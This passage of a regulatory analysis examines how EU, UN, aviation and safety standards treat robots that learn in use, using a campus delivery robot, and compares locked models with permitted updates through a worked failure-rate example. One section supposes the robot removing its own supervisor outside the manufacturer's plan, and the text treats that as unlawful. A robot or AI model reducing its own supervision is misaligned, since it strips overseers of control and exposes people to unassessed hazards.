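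In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, carmakers need an approved system for managing software updates. They must record which software version each vehicle has and check whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, they must go back to the approval authority. This process suits periodic releases better than a car that changes a little after every trip. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to record when the system asks the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. A competence model needs similar records for training, although the regulation requires them so that it is clear who was in control.

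The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained and frozen before approval, and excludes learning in operation. Manufacturers therefore have no established route to approval for an aircraft system that learns in flight, though the exclusion isn't a permanent ban. The omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

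UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe. Developers must update the case when the product changes and monitor for signs that their assumptions no longer hold. The standard doesn't specify how many clean crossings are enough. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, so a campus delivery robot is outside its scope. The revision's main additions concern functional safety, people working alongside robots, and cybersecurity, not learning in use.

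### If the robot revises only its competence estimate

Even if the campus robot's policy and permissions stay fixed, a change in its estimate of the chance of an override can affect its route and how often it asks for help. The Machinery Regulation doesn't specify whether such an estimate is one of the "settings or rules" that the machine must not change dangerously.

A manufacturer could deal with this uncertainty by testing the robot with the estimate set to its most confident value everywhere. If the robot is still acceptably safe at every level its profile permits, no later update to the estimate can take it beyond what the manufacturer has tested. If it isn't, safety depends partly on the estimate, so the manufacturer should treat the estimate as part of a safety function, and the model would probably need independent assessment.

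### If the robot grants itself less supervision

The Machinery Regulation allows for machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", so a manufacturer may plan for a robot to need less supervision over time. The manufacturer would have to include this plan in the original risk assessment, along with the highest level of autonomy the robot can ever reach at each kind of crossing.

A robot that removes its own supervisor outside that plan would break the regulation if the change could create a hazard. The supervisor's permission wouldn't make the change lawful, because the rule also covers changes made by operators. Gated exploration is therefore not enough, since it protects only against levels of autonomy that the supervisor would never allow. The robot must also keep its supervisory function active, whatever it has learned.

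It is still unclear how much evidence the manufacturer needs before the robot moves up a level. The regulation sets no minimum number of trials and doesn't require anyone to measure the supervisor's vigilance.

### If the robot retrains its policy

A new policy can change how the robot moves, so the manufacturer must make sure the robot still meets the safety requirements. If the policy performs safety functions, the usual EU type-examination procedure also requires the manufacturer to tell the notified body about changes that may affect compliance and get additional approval for them. If a separate, fixed controller performs those functions, the developer may be able to retrain the policy without this step. But the controller would have to cover every relevant danger, and the Waymo case shows how easily a developer can miss one.

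Retraining on the robot itself is harder to justify. The manufacturer would have to show in advance that no sequence of corrections could teach the robot something dangerous, unless the fixed controller keeps the robot safe enough under any policy it might learn.

The university could also retrain the robot without the manufacturer. If this counts as a substantial modification, the university takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must arrange a new assessment. But the definition is narrow, because the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk and must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Suppose retraining doubles the rate at which the robot pulls out in front of cyclists, and the university can fix this by restoring the old policy. The robot is more dangerous, but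 the change may not meet the definition because it doesn't require a new protective device.

### Locked models or permitted change?

Locking a model lets the manufacturer, the regulator and an accident investigator all examine the same version. However, a locked model can still become less safe as conditions change, and slow approval can delay the fix for a known fault.

Suppose a fleet makes 2,000 crossings a day and fails on 1% of them. A good update would halve the failure rate, while a bad one would double it. Approval takes 90 days and catches every bad update. Delaying a good update by 90 days causes 900 extra failures. Releasing a bad update immediately causes 140 extra failures if engineers withdraw it after a week. If all failures are equally serious, immediate release causes fewer failures than waiting for approval unless more than about 87% of updates are bad. But if nobody notices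 a bad update for a year, it causes 7,300 extra failures, and the threshold falls to about 11%.

The case for permitting change therefore depends on how quickly the manufacturer can detect a bad update. It is weakest where supervisors are inattentive, failures leave no record, or a single failure could kill someone.

Regulators could also require approval only for changes that reduce supervision, making it easy to restrict a robot's autonomy and slower to expand it. Even cautious changes would need limits, since a robot that learns to stop whenever it is unsure may stop in the middle of a road.
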